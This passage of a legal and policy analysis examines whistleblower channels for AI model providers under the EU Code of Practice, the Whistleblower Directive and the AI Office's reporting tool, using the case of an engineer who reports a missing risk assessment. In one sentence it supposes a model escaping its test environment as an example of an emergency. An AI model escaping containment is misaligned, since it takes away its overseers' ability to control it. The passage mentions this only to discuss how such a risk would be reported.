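Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote the culture, and the indicators are only examples of it. The Code's glossary supports this reading. Under the glossary, a list introduced by "including" is the minimum a signatory must do, but Measure 8.3 introduces its list with "examples of indicators" and ends it with "and/or". A company could therefore run no staff survey and still argue that it fulfils the Measure in other ways.

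The Measure also contains no deadlines, although the Code sets many elsewhere. A signatory has two days to tell the AI Office that its model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and normally 14 days to answer questions from companies that build on the model. If copyright holders complain that a signatory has broken its copyright commitments, the signatory must act diligently and within a reasonable time, unless the complaint is clearly unfounded or a repeat. The Code has no equivalent requirement for staff reports, such as an engineer's report of a missing risk assessment.

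The first draft may have gone further. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, complained that a later version considerably diluted safeguards and described its whistleblower protections as "seemingly stripped back".

### How the indicators compare with the Directive

Article 9 of the Directive regulates how a company handles each report, while the Code's indicators are more about whether the channel works overall.

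| | Article 9 of the Directive | Measure 8.3 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Within seven days | Not mentioned |
| Follow-up | Diligent, by an impartial designated person or department | Company acts on reports "appropriately" |
| Feedback | Within three months | Not mentioned |
| Information for staff | How to report to authorities | The company's whistleblower policy, every year |
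| Staff's trust in the channel | Not mentioned | Anonymous surveys |
| Legal force | Binding through national law | Examples within a voluntary commitment |

The survey is the most useful addition. A company can acknowledge every report on time and still have a channel that nobody trusts, and the Directive gives it no reason to find out. The number of reports is harder to interpret, because a year without any could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to report a problem. The Code also does not indicate how much use counts as active.

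Under the Code's glossary, follow-up is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. If the engineer's report is correct, the company therefore has to do something about the missing assessment, and a reply alone would not be enough. But under the Code, the company could fix the problem without ever telling the engineer, which the Directive does not allow.

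The indicator on retaliation is broader than the Directive in that it covers information about systemic risks whether or not anyone has broken the law. An employee who tells the AI Office that a model still under development gives effective help with building a weapon may have no breach to report, but a signatory that punished them would be acting against the indicator. The indicator is also surprisingly narrow, because it mentions people who inform authorities, and perhaps people who publish, but not people who report only to the company. The employee could hardly sue on the basis of the indicator, since it is only an example in a voluntary code.

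Following the Code does not excuse a signatory from complying with the Directive. Under one of the chapter's recitals, Measure 8.3 is "without prejudice to" obligations under the Directive and national whistleblower laws, in conjunction with Article 87. If the engineer's company misses the deadline for feedback, it cannot use good survey results as a defence. Because the recital mentions both the Directive and the national laws, it does not help settle whether Article 87 binds companies by itself.

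The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), issued by the EU Publications Office in October, examines how to interpret Commitment 8. It describes Measure 8.3 as requiring both the promotion of a healthy risk culture and appropriate measures to ensure that the responsible people approach risk in a balanced way. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and analyses Measure 8.3 in less depth. It recommends priorities for implementing each measure but provides a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1.

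The study's method may also help in interpreting the reporting indicators. It is based on the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose, along with proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that EU rules should be read so that they have a practical effect. For Measure 8.3, the related law includes the Directive, which the recital names. Under any reading that considers the purpose, a company that publishes a good whistleblower policy but ignores the reports it receives would be hard to defend.

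### Who checks the channel inside the company

Measure 8.1 asks signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the supervisory board or a similar independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run research or product development.
- **Support and monitoring**, which includes conducting risk assessments, goes to an executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer.
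- **Assurance** goes to someone like the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the company's risk processes are adequate. Outside auditors may help.

In smaller companies, the board can do the last of these jobs itself by reviewing the processes periodically.

The Measure does not mention whistleblowing, but the glossary classifies the measures under Commitments 7 to 10, including Measure 8.3, as "governance mitigations" for systemic risk. Since assurance covers the company's mitigation measures, the head of internal audit should presumably also examine whether staff use the channel and whether the company acts on their reports.

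The division of roles also affects who should receive the engineer's report. The chief risk officer was responsible for conducting the missing assessment, so the head of internal audit, who had no part in it and reports to the board, comes closer to the impartial person the Directive requires. A head of audit who receives reports should not also judge how well the channel works, and the company would need an outside auditor or a board committee for that.

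### What the company must be able to show the AI Office

Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep records of how they assess and mitigate systemic risk, including their key decisions, and show these records to the AI Office on request. Postponing a release because of the engineer's report would surely count as a key decision. The rules of the internal channel and the results of staff surveys probably belong in these records too, as evidence of compliance with Measure 8.3.

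The company may compile this information when the AI Office asks and does not need to keep it in one place. This rule is weak for a reporting channel because a company without a case register cannot reliably reconstruct how it handled a report two years ago, even if it can gather its policies and survey results in a week.

The first part of Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep technical documentation, such as detailed descriptions of their evaluations, for at least ten years after a model's release. This period does not clearly apply to the records of processes and decisions. Either way, a company should not use it to justify keeping the engineer's name for a decade, because the Directive allows companies to store reports only for as long as necessary. The company can keep an anonymised summary with the dates and the outcome, which is also safer to send to the AI Office.

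According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI also signed, but only the safety and security chapter. The list includes none of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

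Measure 8.3 is relevant to fewer companies than the 21 on the list. Many of them are smaller companies, and the safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. The chairs of the groups that drafted it assumed that the duties on systemic risk would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, other companies may sign the chapter voluntarily but must then specify which of their models they will apply it to.

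The European Commission announced that it would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A signatory can therefore expect questions from the AI Office about its risk culture, while a company that did not sign, such as Meta, has to show by other means that it manages systemic risks adequately. The Directive applies in the same way to signatories and non-signatories.

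Signing also does not guarantee that a company writes much about its culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers a few months after the Code came out. Eight of them scored 10% or less on risk culture. Commitments to let staff speak up varied widely. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, which is not on the list of signatories, arguably made the strongest. The scores assess what companies wrote. xAI received one score of 50% for stating in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security", which reveals little about what happens when an engineer complains.

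### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

When the Code appeared, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for its safety and security chapter pointed out the limits of existing legal protection for whistleblowers. They recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel that would allow anonymous communication and give people the same rights they have when reporting to national authorities. The AI Office opened its AI Act Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025, as Agence Europe reported.

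The tool is open to people with a professional connection to a model provider. These include current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of a company's management or supervisory bodies, according to the Commission's explanation quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). An outside tester who notices a missing risk assessment can therefore use it, even if the company refuses to open its internal channel to contractors.

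The tool also covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. According to Latvijas Banka, these are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. Someone at a bank that uses another company's software to sort job applications would normally have to go to a national authority.

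The AI Office has two other channels, but neither would suit the engineer. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes one for complaints from the general public and one for companies that build on a provider's model. Neither accepts anonymous complaints. According to the European Commission, the public channel also excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, so members of the public cannot use it to report a provider they suspect of skipping its risk assessment. The AI Office therefore depends more on insiders to report such breaches.

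A reporting person can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. According to the European Commission, the tool's secure inbox lets them follow the progress of their report and answer questions from the AI Office without revealing who they are. For a report like the engineer's, the AI Office would want to ask where the assessment should have been and who normally writes it, which it could not do without the inbox.

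The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) published an analysis, *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), on the day of the launch. According to the analysis, three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and the AI Office needs the reporting person's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. AIWI considers the confidentiality rules stricter than those of earlier EU-level channels. It had advised the AI Office on the tool's policies, so it is not neutral, and it admits that it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

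### How long the AI Office has to respond

According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and states within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

If the engineer used the tool on Monday 7 September 2026, confirmation would be due by Wednesday 16 September, two days later than from the company. The engineer would know by Friday 25 September whether the AI Office considers itself competent. If the AI Office takes the full seven working days to confirm, and the three months run from that confirmation, as they do under the Directive, feedback would be due by 16 December, or by 16 March 2027 in an exceptional case.

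The AI Office's decision on whether it is competent to handle a report is a useful extra step. Companies have no equivalent duty, so an engineer may wait three months before learning that a company considers the concern outside the Directive. According to AIWI, the AI Office also refers cases outside its remit to national channels.

These limits are the AI Office's own commitments. The Directive's deadlines bind the authorities that Member States designate, so an engineer who hears nothing from the AI Office by 16 December cannot simply rely on the Directive's deadlines. The chairs had wanted the tool to offer the same public disclosure options as national channels, but the AI Office cannot create these itself because they depend on Article 15 of the Directive.

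### Eight months of confidentiality without protection

From November 2025 until 2 August 2026, the AI Office accepted reports about breaches of the AI Act but could not promise legal protection to the people who sent them. Pingen notes that confidentiality was the main safeguard. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) covered the launch under the heading of secure and confidential reporting. Creatives Unite quoted the Commission's warning that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act had no legal protection against retaliation.

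Confidentiality protects whistleblowers only as long as nobody can guess who they are. Suppose the engineer had asked four colleagues about the missing assessment in March 2026 and then reported it through the tool. If the AI Office had asked the company for the assessment a few weeks later, the release manager could probably have guessed who reported it, even though the AI Office had kept the engineer's name secret.

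The Directive already protected some reports, such as those that also concerned a breach of data protection law. AIWI argued that the Directive had covered the AI Act from the start because the Act is a product safety law. This argument was too uncertain to rely on, since the Directive lists the laws it covers, and AIWI itself told insiders to expect no protection in the EU until August 2026. Engineers in Ireland or France were probably better protected because national law there was broader, but their protection would still have depended on how that law treats reports to EU bodies.

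Someone who used the tool during those months and still works at the company could consider reporting the matter again. The Directive covers a new report made after 2 August 2026 if the breach continues or new facts have come to light, and probably even if neither is true. A new report would not help someone the company had already dismissed over the first one.

### What Article 6(4) changes

Article 6(4) of the Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as people who report to national authorities, but only if the breach falls within the Directive's scope. This condition was the obstacle to protecting people who used the AI Office's reporting tool until August 2026, when Article 87 of the AI Act extended the Directive to breaches of the Act.

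If the company retaliates, the engineer can now rely on the Directive, but still has to show that they made the report. Anyone who uses the tool anonymously should keep their access to the inbox, since it may be their only proof that they made the report.

Article 6(4) protects the person reporting but does not regulate how the AI Office handles the report. It also depends on national law, and the Commission found in 2024 that some national laws did not expressly protect people who report to EU bodies. In those countries, the engineer would be relying on a court to read the law in line with the Directive. Reporting to a national authority as well would reduce that risk.

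The largest group without this protection may be staff outside the EU. AIWI confirms that they can use the tool, but expects EU protection against retaliation to cover only people whose employment contracts fall under EU law. An employee in California would have to rely on confidentiality, much as everyone did before August 2026. AIWI says American staff may be able to use the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme instead if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure and legal advice.

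### Does a direct route weaken internal channels?

In 2018 employers wanted staff to report internally first, partly so that companies could fix problems early. The AI Office's reporting tool makes it more tempting to skip this step. An engineer who would have hesitated to contact an unfamiliar national authority can now write anonymously to AI specialists. The company might then learn of the missing assessment only when the AI Office asks for it, although it could have found this out itself in a day or two.

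AIWI expects the opposite effect. It argues that strong channels at regulators push companies to make their internal ones safer and more independent, and says this has happened in the EU and the United States. Since AIWI also describes the tool as the first of its kind for AI, those examples must come from other fields. In its survey of people at leading AI companies, one respondent wanted a channel where they could feel certain that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate". This shows demand for an official channel, but not that companies respond by improving their own.

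Still, the argument is plausible for companies that signed the Code. Under Measure 8.3, active use of the internal channel counts as a sign of a healthy culture. If a signatory's records show no internal reports in a year when the AI Office received five about the company, the AI Office can conclude that staff do not trust the channel. To avoid this, a company has to give staff reasons to report internally first, such as a designated person independent of the release team and informative feedback.

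This works only if staff know about the tool and the company believes the AI Office will act on reports. The Directive helps with the first, because a model provider that never mentions the AI Office to its staff probably breaches its duty to inform them about external reporting. The second depends on enforcement, and AIWI said in 2025 that the AI Office had yet to demonstrate this.

The AI Office's tool cannot replace the company's channel in an emergency, such as a model getting out of its test environment, because the AI Office may take fourteen working days just to decide whether the case falls within its remit. The employee should alert the company immediately and can report to the AI Office the same day.

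## 2024 to 2026: what reviews found about channels in practice

Several reviews from 2024 to 2026 give some idea of how internal channels fail, though none studied AI companies separately. Their evidence comes mostly from national laws, interviews and consultations, and very little of it from companies' own files.

### How well the national laws match the Directive

The European Commission published the first official review, *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937*, in July 2024. The Commission compared the laws of 24 countries with the Directive but did not examine how those laws worked in practice, because they were too new for meaningful information to be available.

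Its finding that most countries got some part of Article 9 wrong therefore concerns what national laws require of companies. It doesn't show how well companies handle reports, because their practice can be better or worse than the law requires.

Several countries also left out some of the things people can report besides proven breaches, such as reasonable suspicions, very likely breaches and attempts at concealment. The engineer only suspects that the company skipped its risk assessment, so under a law that omits suspicions, the company could argue that it has received no report of a breach.

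The Court of Justice has so far punished governments only for being late to adopt whistleblower rules. In March 2025 it fined Germany, Czechia, Estonia, Luxembourg and Hungary for failing to adopt them (Meijer, 2025, *EU Court Fines Five Countries for Lacking Whistleblower Protection*). Germany's fine was €34 million. Poland had lost a similar case in 2024. According to the Whistleblowing Monitor, the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the content of any national law by April 2026.

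Milder pressure has had some effect. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) reports that Bulgaria, Greece, Ireland, Latvia and Romania have amended their original laws. Several of these amendments followed Commission feedback or were a condition for EU recovery money.

The most systematic comparison of EU countries' whistleblower laws is *Raising the Floor*, which the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, published in April 2026 with the Whistleblowing International Network. It scores all 27 countries' laws, as they stood on 31 December 2025, against 20 standards, with one point for each standard substantially met and half a point for each partly met. The average was 14.2 out of 20. Cyprus and Romania scored highest, with 18. Germany scored lowest, with 10, because of weaknesses in its rules on the burden of proof and remedies rather than a lack of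 channels.

Duties to acknowledge reports, investigate them and give feedback scored 88.9% across the EU in the Government Accountability Project's review. This score seems to contradict the Commission's finding on Article 9 because the two reviews measured different things. The Project could give a law a full point despite minor drafting gaps, while the Commission looked for any element that a country had transposed incorrectly. Some countries had also amended their laws in the meantime.

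The lowest score, 14.8%, was for protecting "duty speech", disclosures that people make as part of their normal work. Most countries protect these disclosures only if people make them through the prescribed channels. If the engineer's job includes checking release documents, an email telling the release manager that the risk assessment is missing would be duty speech. The engineer might have no protection until they reported the same thing through the company's channel.

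Both organisations campaign for stronger laws and chose the scoring standards. This is less of a problem than it would be in a study of practice, because anyone can check a score against the law. But the scores measure what a law could achieve if followed, so Romania's 18 does not show that Romanian channels work.

### What happens to reports inside organisations

Romania's score is very different from what civil society groups there told the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil society organisations. They said that an internal channel in the public sector is often just a generic email address, and that management or someone close to it reads the messages. Trade unions added that some authorities and companies had created procedures largely as a formality, without explaining them to staff.

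These accounts appear in the technical annex to the EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937*. The Committee consulted 84 organisations in early 2026, including 67 during in-person and virtual visits to Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania. It also received 40 replies to a questionnaire, including 13 from public authorities and only four from business and employer organisations.

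Channels in large private companies seem to work better. Italian employers described encrypted platforms that are open around the clock and let staff exchange messages anonymously with the people handling their report. Latvian business groups had heard of no significant technical problems among their members.

Italian unions and employers both told the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) that large companies usually have a dedicated committee or compliance unit for reports. The unions also mentioned cases in which senior managers had discouraged further investigation of sensitive reports. Because employers and unions have opposing interests, their agreement that the systems exist is fairly convincing. The EESC collected opinions and did not inspect case files, so it is unknown how often managers interfere.

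Companies also receive many reports that do not belong in the channel. Italian civil society organisations said that a high proportion of reports were personal grievances or internal political disputes. They partly blamed poor explanations, since many organisations put a whistleblowing button on their website but say little about who can report what.

People who had used the channels were more critical. VoiceGuard, an EU-funded project, interviewed 16 whistleblowers in Bulgaria, Czechia, Greece, Luxembourg, Romania and Spain for its *Needs Analysis*, released in March 2026. It also held focus groups with 32 professionals, such as lawyers, judges and psychologists, in all of these countries except Luxembourg.

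Most of the whistleblowers received no acknowledgment or heard nothing further about their report. One said that after a serious report "everything disappears into a black box". Experts in the focus groups called such channels "compliance theater", meaning they exist on paper but do not function. One expert said that an organisation's first reaction is to find out who made the report rather than analyse its contents.

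The study is good evidence of how a channel can fail, but it cannot show how often this happens. VoiceGuard found participants through professional networks, civil society organisations and legal clinics, where people whose reports went smoothly are less likely to turn up. The researchers acknowledge this bias and that participants may have misremembered events. Most of the cases came from the public sector.

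The main finding also combines two failures, a missing acknowledgment and a lack of follow-up communication, and covers authorities' channels as well as internal ones. Seven of the 16 people had relied on authorities or gone public because they did not trust internal channels, so few people can have described a private company missing the seven-day limit, and the study does not report how many.

### The contrasting result from Luxembourg

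VoiceGuard also gave a short questionnaire to some of the whistleblowers, and the answers from Luxembourg were much better than the rest.

| Answer | Luxembourg | Four other countries |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation handled the report professionally | 4 of 5 | 1 of 8 |
| The report led to concrete changes | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| The person felt protected from retaliation | 3 of 5 | 1 of 8 |

VoiceGuard concludes that effective protection is possible under the Directive and that resistance in local cultures explains the failures elsewhere. The first conclusion is reasonable, since even a few good experiences show that a channel can work. But five people from Luxembourg are too few to support the claim about local cultures.

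Other explanations are possible. All five in the Luxembourg group had reported internally, whereas many of the others had avoided internal channels because they distrusted them, so the Luxembourg group may have worked for better employers. The private-sector and NGO cases also came mainly from Luxembourg, Greece and Romania, so part of the contrast may be between private employers and public bodies. VoiceGuard tried and failed to organise a focus group in Luxembourg, which left it with no local professionals to ask. Passing a law promptly can hardly be the reason, since the Court fined Luxembourg and four other countries for being late.

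VoiceGuard also found that being kept informed did little to reassure people if nothing changed. Seven respondents saw their report lead to changes, and all four people who felt protected were among them. But five of the seven were from Luxembourg, so something else about conditions there could explain the pattern. The finding is still plausible, because an engineer who receives timely updates but sees the model go on sale without a risk assessment has little reason to trust the channel next time.

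### No figures on the seven-day and three-month limits

None of these reviews, including those critical of how the channels work, gives a figure for how often companies acknowledge reports within seven days or give feedback within three months.

One reason is that the Directive does not require anyone to collect this information. Under Article 27, governments send the Commission annual statistics, where available centrally, on the reports that authorities receive, the resulting investigations and their outcomes, and the money involved. These statistics do not cover reports made to companies.

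Even for authorities, many countries submit partial data that the Commission cannot compare across countries, according to NEIWA, the network of whistleblowing authorities. NEIWA wants the Directive to require standardised data from authorities' channels, but that requirement would not cover companies. The EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, the report that the annex accompanies, calls more broadly for systematic data on procedures, outcomes and follow-up.

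Slovenia already requires organisations that must have an internal channel to send data on the previous year's reports to its anti-corruption commission by 1 March each year, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev* on the website of the commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije). If every country did this and asked for the dates of acknowledgment and feedback, it would be easy to calculate how often companies meet the time limits. Companies would be reporting on themselves, but somebody could check a sample.

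The number of reports does not show whether anyone answered them on time. For Transparency International's *How Effective is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?*, Rebegea and Terracol (2026) examined how the laws work in practice with the help of 19 national experts. According to Nowers's summary, organisations and authorities are processing few formally recognised whistleblowing reports, which suggests limited awareness, narrow readings of the law and too little access to advice. Nowers and Terracol also mention real increases in some countries since the Directive came into force, which can be true even if the numbers remain low.

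### Penalties that authorities rarely impose

Rebegea and Terracol also found that penalties for breaking the rules range from €15 to €1 million depending on the country, but authorities and courts rarely impose them and tend to choose the lower end when they do. The range covers violations such as retaliation and breaches of confidentiality, so it doesn't show what a company would pay for acknowledging a report late.

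NEIWA confirms that sanctions are often too weak to deter anyone or rarely applied. Its members are the authorities themselves, so they are well placed to judge, although they also have an interest in obtaining more powers. In Romania, civil society groups told the EESC that they had repeatedly alerted the National Integrity Agency to institutions that failed to publish or properly structure their channels, and had seen no sanctions follow. Nowers and Terracol, however, mention a handful of cases with significant penalties for retaliation.

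The spring 2026 reports agree on most of this, but partly because they relied on some of the same experts. Nowers contributed to the Transparency International report and reviewed the Irish assessment for the Government Accountability Project, whose other reviewers included several national branches of Transparency International. The EESC's consultation is a better check because employers took part in it.

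### Should the EU reopen the Directive?

The Commission's evaluation under Article 27 was still under way in late November 2026, almost a year after the Directive's deadline. The Commission had received 74 submissions to its first call for evidence. According to Nowers and Terracol, more than half came from individual whistleblowers, many of whom described bad experiences.

The Commission's expert group met in Brussels on 27 November. Its agenda included national statistics for 2024 and 2025 and the preliminary findings of the study behind the evaluation. The Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije, which took part, did not disclose the findings in its notice of the meeting, but it noted that the discussion increasingly concerns how countries apply their own laws. In 2024 the European Commission promised a report by the end of 2026 on whether the Directive needs amending.

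NEIWA wants the Directive amended to widen its scope and add a duty to accept anonymous reports. It has also asked for minimum standards for sanctions, independent supervisory authorities with powers to investigate and enforce, and regular government reports on enforcement.

Campaigners for whistleblowers mostly want to leave the Directive's text unchanged, though they agree it has gaps. Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* argues that the main weaknesses lie in national laws and their application, and that reopening the Directive could undermine existing protection. Nowers and Terracol expect businesses to use a revision to push for raising the threshold for internal channels from 50 to 250 workers, in the name of simplification. They would prefer the Commission to issue guidance, publish the annual data and take governments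 to court over faulty laws.

This approach could greatly help people who suffer retaliation, because the Directive already contains strong rules that many countries have transposed badly. It would help less with internal channels. The Commission can sue a government that left out the seven-day limit, but it would struggle to sue one that sets no penalty for companies that miss it, since Article 23 does not require one. Article 27 also does not require governments to collect data from companies. A country can introduce the penalty and the data collection on its own, but only an amendment would oblige every country to do so.

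The campaigners fear what else a revision might change. If the threshold were raised to 250 workers, a company with 120 would no longer be required to have a channel, and the engineer there could report only to an authority unless the company kept its channel voluntarily. NEIWA's members also disagree about what to change. Some asked for an explicit exception that would let corporate groups share channels, while others wanted the Directive to state that a group channel can never replace a local one.

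## August 2026: which model providers must have a channel, and what they have published

The Directive requires employers with 50 or more workers to run an internal channel, but the company that develops an AI model is often not the one that employs the engineer. At most of the leading developers, the model provider is American, while staff in the EU typically work for a subsidiary.

Being a model provider under the AI Act doesn't trigger the duty to have an internal channel. That duty generally applies to companies with 50 or more workers, so a developer with 30 workers in Lyon may have to assess its model's risks without having to run a channel.

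Appointing a representative in the EU does not oblige a provider to set up a reporting channel. The AI Act requires most providers from outside the EU to have an authorised representative there, who keeps the model's technical documentation and deals with the AI Office. A small law firm could do this. If the firm has 50 or more workers, it needs a channel for its own staff, but it does not have to open that channel to the provider's staff.

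A subsidiary can't reject a report just because its parent committed the breach. Article 5 of the Whistleblower Directive also covers breaches in another organisation that the reporting person deals with through work. If an engineer at an Irish subsidiary with 180 workers reports that the American parent skipped the risk assessment, the subsidiary still has to handle the report and will have to ask the parent for the assessment.

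### An invented group

Suppose an American provider has three subsidiaries in the EU, with 180 workers in Ireland, 60 in France and 30 in Germany.

| Subsidiary | Must it have a channel? | May it share resources? |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 180 workers | Yes | Yes, with the French company |
| France, 60 workers | Yes | Yes, with the Irish company |
| Germany, 30 workers | No | It may join the others voluntarily |

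The Irish and French companies can share a reporting platform and a team of investigators. If the engineer works in Paris, an investigator from Dublin may look for the missing assessment, but the French company remains responsible for giving feedback and dealing with the breach. The two companies could also use the parent's investigators, on the conditions the Commission set in 2021.

The 30 people in Germany can report to a German authority, but the group would do well to give them access to a channel too.

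If the Irish company hires 80 more people, it will have 260 workers and can no longer share resources under Article 8(6). It will need its own people, or an outside firm, to receive and investigate reports. Irish law doesn't settle whether the American parent counts as an outside firm, which is the old dispute about group-wide channels. The French company will still be small enough to share but will have no company to share with, so it could investigate alone or turn to the parent's team. The Directive gives no grace period, so the Irish company should have its own arrangements ready before it makes the hires.

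The result also depends on which company in the group employs the workers. If the Irish company employed all 270 people in the original example, and the Paris and Berlin offices were only branches, it would be a single legal entity above the limit and could not share. If the American parent employed everyone directly, the legal entity would have perhaps thousands of workers, and the Directive doesn't specify whether those outside the EU count towards the threshold.

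### The real companies

OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, dates from March 2023. Its ultimate parent is OpenAI, Inc. in the United States, according to OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024. The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI’s first year doing business in Ireland* reports that the subsidiary has provided services directly to EU users since 15 February 2024.

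OpenAI's Irish workforce passed the threshold before Article 87 applied, assuming that nearly all its Dublin employees work for the subsidiary. OpenAI had 60 employees in Dublin in February 2026 (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT developer OpenAI hires new sales chief for EMEA hub in Dublin*, 2026), more than 100 in late July (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expands Dublin presence with 250 new roles*) and more than 120 by October (Telecompaper, *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin*). OpenAI Ireland can therefore share resources for now, but probably not for long. Telecompaper describes 450 new jobs, whereas The Irish Times' *OpenAI to create 200 jobs in Dublin* (2026) gives 450 as the eventual total. Either number would take the subsidiary well past the 249-worker limit for sharing resources. OpenAI also has offices in Paris and Munich, where its duties depend on which company employs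 the staff and how many there are.

It is less certain whether Anthropic must have a channel. In March 2026 it announced 200 additional jobs in Dublin by 2027 and an office six times the size of its old one, according to IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026). If each person gets as much space in the new office as in the old, Anthropic had about 40 people in Dublin in March and will have about 240 after the hiring. This estimate is very rough, since companies often crowd an old office before they move, and no Irish accounts seem to be available to confirm the headcount. On these numbers, Anthropic would have needed a channel as soon as the first ten hires brought it to 50 workers.

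Google and Meta are clear cases. Both have had their European headquarters in Dublin for many years, with far more than 249 workers. Mistral is a French company with its head office in Paris and several hundred employees. It differs from the others because the company that develops the models is itself an employer in the EU. If a risk assessment is missing, the people who should have written it therefore probably work for the company that receives the report.

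At the American companies, those people may well work elsewhere. In February, OpenAI's Dublin staff worked in engineering, sales, privacy, user operations, finance and human resources. Anthropic plans similar jobs. Its European research office is in Zurich, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to triple international headcount, add offices following latest funding round* (2025), and Switzerland is not in the EU.

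### A safety researcher in San Francisco or London

If the engineer is a safety researcher whom the American parent employs in San Francisco, does the Irish subsidiary have to let them use its channel?

The Irish subsidiary doesn't have to accept the researcher's report, because Article 8(2) requires the channel to be open to "the entity's workers" and the researcher works for the parent. The subsidiary may still choose to accept it. For example, the Directive lets companies accept reports from people who work under their suppliers, and a parent that provides its subsidiary with models is arguably a supplier. If the subsidiary itself employs the researcher and lets them work from London, it has to accept the report on the wording of Article 8(2), which doesn't distinguish between workers inside and outside the EU.

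The AI Office's tool accepts reports from staff anywhere, but it is less clear whether the Directive protects the researcher in San Francisco if they use it.

The wording of Article 4 helps the researcher. It covers people in the private or public sector who learned of a breach through work, contains no territorial limit and introduces its list of protected people with "at least". Article 6(4) protects people who report to EU bodies, without mentioning where they live. The Directive's stated purpose of improving the enforcement of EU law also helps. The AI Act binds providers wherever they are established, so protecting only their European staff would leave out many of the people who know whether a provider complies.

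Article 4 of the Directive defines "worker" by reference to Article 45 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which concerns free movement within the EU. Someone who has only ever worked in California fits that definition poorly. A researcher with shares in the company could try to qualify as a shareholder instead, since the shareholder category doesn't refer to the treaty. The Directive also works through national laws, and Irish or French law doesn't normally regulate dismissals in California.

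The strongest objection is practical, because even a court that read Article 4 generously might have no remedy to give. If the American parent dismissed the researcher, an Irish court would have to accept a claim by a Californian against a Californian employer and apply Irish law to it. The Irish subsidiary would be the wrong defendant, because it did not dismiss the researcher.

Koivula and Koch take a middle position in their guide. Regardless of citizenship, they consider people outside the EU covered if they have an EU employment contract, and people inside the EU covered even if their contract is foreign. They cite no authority for this rule, but it is sensible because a European court can probably help in both cases. Under this rule, the Irish subsidiary's researcher in London has a fairly good case. The parent's employee in San Francisco probably has no usable protection under the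 Directive and would have to rely on American law.

A company can promise more than the law requires. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) tells all its personnel, wherever they work, that they may report to outside authorities without notifying the company, and prohibits retaliation against those who do so in good faith. But such a promise may be hard to enforce. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly, and that American employment contracts usually preserve management's discretion.

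### OpenAI's policy and Article 9

OpenAI was the first leading developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, and replaced it with a much longer one on 12 January 2026. The new version's EU appendix protects reports of potential breaches of "applicable EU law" even where the interpretation of the law is uncertain. This wording covers the AI Act without naming it. The protection in uncertain cases is also useful for reports about unreleased models, since lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to them.

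The time limits are less satisfactory because they apply only to "misconduct", which OpenAI handles separately from "AI safety concerns". OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, much faster than Article 9 requires. For an AI safety concern, the compliance team checks with experts whether the right people are making the decision on sufficient information, and tells the reporting person when the review is over. The policy states that this review is not a formal investigation.

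The engineer's report could count as either misconduct or a safety concern. OpenAI treats violations of AI safety law as misconduct, but lists gaps in "launch processes" among its examples of safety concerns. The report belongs under misconduct, because that is where the EU appendix deals with breaches of EU law. If the compliance team treated it as a safety concern, it could follow the policy exactly and still miss the seven-day limit in Irish law. OpenAI could fix this by adding one sentence that applies the limits to every report about EU law.

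Another weakness of the appendix is that it applies only in member states where OpenAI has 50 or more employees. If OpenAI had only 20 employees in Germany, the appendix wouldn't apply to them, though the Directive would still protect them against retaliation.

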